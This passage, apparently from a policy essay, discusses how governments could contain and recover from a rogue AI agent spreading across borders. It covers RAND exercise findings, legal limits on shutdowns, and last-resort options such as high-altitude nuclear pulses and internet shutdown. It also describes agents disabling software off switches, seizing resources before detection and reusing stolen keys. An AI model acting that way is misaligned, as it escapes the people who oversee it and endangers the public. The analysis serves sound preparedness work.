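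The power to shut down a machine normally belongs to its owner and to the country where it stands. A Brazilian minister can block traffic from a server in Finland but can only ask for the server to be turned off, and some hosts will ignore such requests. Just Security mentions an emergency police network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, but only members can use it, and only for police work. A runaway agent may not even count as a police matter. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law requires intentional access, and it is hard to say whose intention an agent's break-in reflects.

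Strong states would also have trouble responding at home. In all four runs of RAND's exercise, participants doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or which companies to call, and many of the robots might have been made abroad. Some suggested physical off switches, because an agent that had taken over a machine could disable a software switch. In two runs, participants discussed whether the public should help. Some favoured letting civilians destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

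Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of many resources before anyone notices.

Containment can do harm abroad. If Washington ordered an American developer to withdraw a model, a hospital in Lima that used it would lose it immediately. The order might still be right, but even a few hours' warning would let the hospital switch to another system. Governments could agree in advance to give that warning unless the agent was moving too fast to allow it.

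### Last resorts

If an AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival, a government might consider far more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three, chosen because the United States could in theory carry them out alone, at short notice and with global reach.

The most extreme is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could burn out electronics below. But the strongest part of the pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about

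15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150.

Even then it might fail, because metal walls without windows cut the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses could also destroy the power grids and communications that people would need to fight back. To other nuclear powers, the launches would look like the start of a nuclear war.

Shutting down the global internet would mean interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnecting key equipment. Vermeer expects this to only partly work, because the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner. A shutdown would also interrupt essential services everywhere.

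His third option is to release another AI to hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. This would be more precise, but it is speculative, and people might lose control of the second system too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or separating networks, which he thinks are probably critical to any real strategy. His results therefore give reason to doubt that states could stop a system that has already spread everywhere, but they aren't evidence against acting early.

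### Recovering

Restoring a damaged system requires a clean copy of it. Participants in every run of RAND's exercise wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, participants also said the agents might have compromised ordinary phone and internet networks, so officials would need a separate, secure way to talk to companies and other governments.

A weak state may lack the backups, the engineers to restore them and the money to pay for both. After the 2022 ransomware attacks on Costa Rica, the United States voluntarily gave the country $25 million to strengthen its cyber defences. For nuclear accidents, a second convention from 1986 sets out how an affected country can ask others for experts and equipment, and its members tell the UN's nuclear agency in advance what they could send. With a similar list for AI, a small country would know which states to ask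 for help.

Even a strong state can't complete the cleanup alone while copies of the system keep running abroad. It may restore a server and lose it again the next day to an agent using the same stolen password, as later agents at OpenAI reused keys that earlier ones had left behind. The cleanup therefore has to include changing every password and key that the agents could have seen, and many of those may belong to companies in other countries.
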